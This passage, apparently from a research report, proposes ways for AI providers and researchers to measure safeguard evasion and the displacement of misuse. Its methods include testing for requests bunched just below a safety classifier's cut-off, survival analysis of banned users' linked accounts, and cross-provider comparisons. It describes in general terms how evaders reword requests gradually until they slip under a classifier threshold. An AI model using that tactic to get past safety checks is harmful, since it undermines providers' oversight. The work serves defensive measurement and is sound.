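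Grok is the clearest case of a single company restricting one service while leaving another open. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the images Grok posted on X at the end of December 2025 showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share was below 10%. Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images, and CIR noted that the website required no login. Nobody measured how many users moved from X to the website. X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers, so the drop reflects a change in who was requesting images as well as in what Grok would generate.

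When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Google searches for VPNs rose, as did the use of Tor bridges, which help people reach blocked websites, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The ordinary users who turned to these tools were trying to return to ChatGPT rather than move to a competitor.

### Tests within one provider

A provider could look for bunching below its own cut-off. It would lower the cut-off for one category, such as hacking, from 0.8 to 0.7, and leave another, such as fraud, unchanged. It would then compare the share of each category's requests that score just below 0.7 before and after the change. If *h* is that share for hacking and *f* the share for fraud, the estimated effect is

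(*h*₁ − *h*₀) − (*f*₁ − *f*₀).

Suppose the share of requests just below the detector's cut-off rises from 2.0% to 2.9% for hacking and from 1.5% to 1.7% for fraud. The effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.7 percentage points. Evaders can cause this without knowing the cut-off, because someone who rewords a request a little at a time and stops at the first success will often end up just below it.

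The test needs several precautions:

- The provider should score all requests with the same version of the classifier, because retraining would shift the scores.
- It should make the change without notice, as the Philippine government did with its inspection threshold. Otherwise evaders may adapt early.
- Reviewers should read a random sample of the requests just below the line, since honest users reword blocked requests too.
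- The analysis has to allow for people who send many requests. With 100,000 requests per category in each period, an effect of 0.7 points would be about eight standard errors if all requests were independent. In one of Kireyev's samples, allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times larger. The same correction here would leave the effect at about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

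A second test would use payment details or devices to link banned users to their later accounts. If evaders are learning, each new account should last longer than the previous one. The provider should compare accounts held by the same person, because people who reach a third account are probably more skilled than those who stopped at one.

Some accounts will still be open when the study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. The standard solution is to calculate survival in steps:

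*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*),

where *nᵢ* is the number of accounts under observation at the start of period *i* and *dᵢ* the number banned during it. Suppose the provider bans 20 of 100 accounts in their first week. Of the other 80, 40 are too new to have had a second week, and it bans 10 of the remaining 40 in theirs. The chance of surviving two weeks is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Simply counting 30 bans among 100 accounts would suggest 70%.

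This test will miss the best evaders because the provider will fail to link their accounts. A longer account lifetime may also mean that the user has stopped misusing the model, so reviewers would need to check a sample of the surviving accounts.

A provider could test whether visible refusals help evaders learn faster by randomly assigning accounts to immediate refusals or silent review. This would mean answering some prohibited requests, so it would be acceptable only for requests where one answer does little harm, such as requests for spam. Kireyev's method avoids this problem by using existing logs, which cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to label. It works only if the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses similar prompts, so it would reveal little about a classifier that always gives the same verdict.

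Simply comparing users who met a refusal with users who didn't would be misleading. For one model in the study, that comparison suggested refusals reduced further engagement by 21 points. Adjusting for the prompts shrank the estimate to 3 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

### Tests across providers

Displacement between companies would be easiest to measure when one of them tightens its rules for a single category. Suppose provider A tightens its rules on hacking, and confirmed hacking misuse there falls by 400 cases a week relative to fraud. If it rises by a combined 150 cases a week at providers B and C, again relative to fraud, roughly 38% of the misuse lost at A has reappeared at B and C. The other 250 cases may have stopped, moved to an open-weight model or become harder to detect.

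All three companies would have to review random samples to the same standard throughout. Otherwise, a harder search at B and C could be mistaken for displacement, as with the customs seizures after the New York order. The companies could share weekly counts without sharing conversations or account details.

Outside researchers have a harder task because providers can change their models without announcement, as *Silent Updates* (2026) describes, so a researcher may not know when the "before" period ended. Some contracts also limit testing. Cohere's terms restrict benchmarking, and in July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. Press reports linked the withdrawal to benchmarking.

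Researchers can still track evidence from outside the companies, such as the price of resold accounts, forum requests for workarounds and the number of attacks. Attack counts are particularly useful because they include attacks made with models running on private computers, where no provider can see the activity. But they also include attacks made without AI, so a modest change in AI misuse could be hard to detect.
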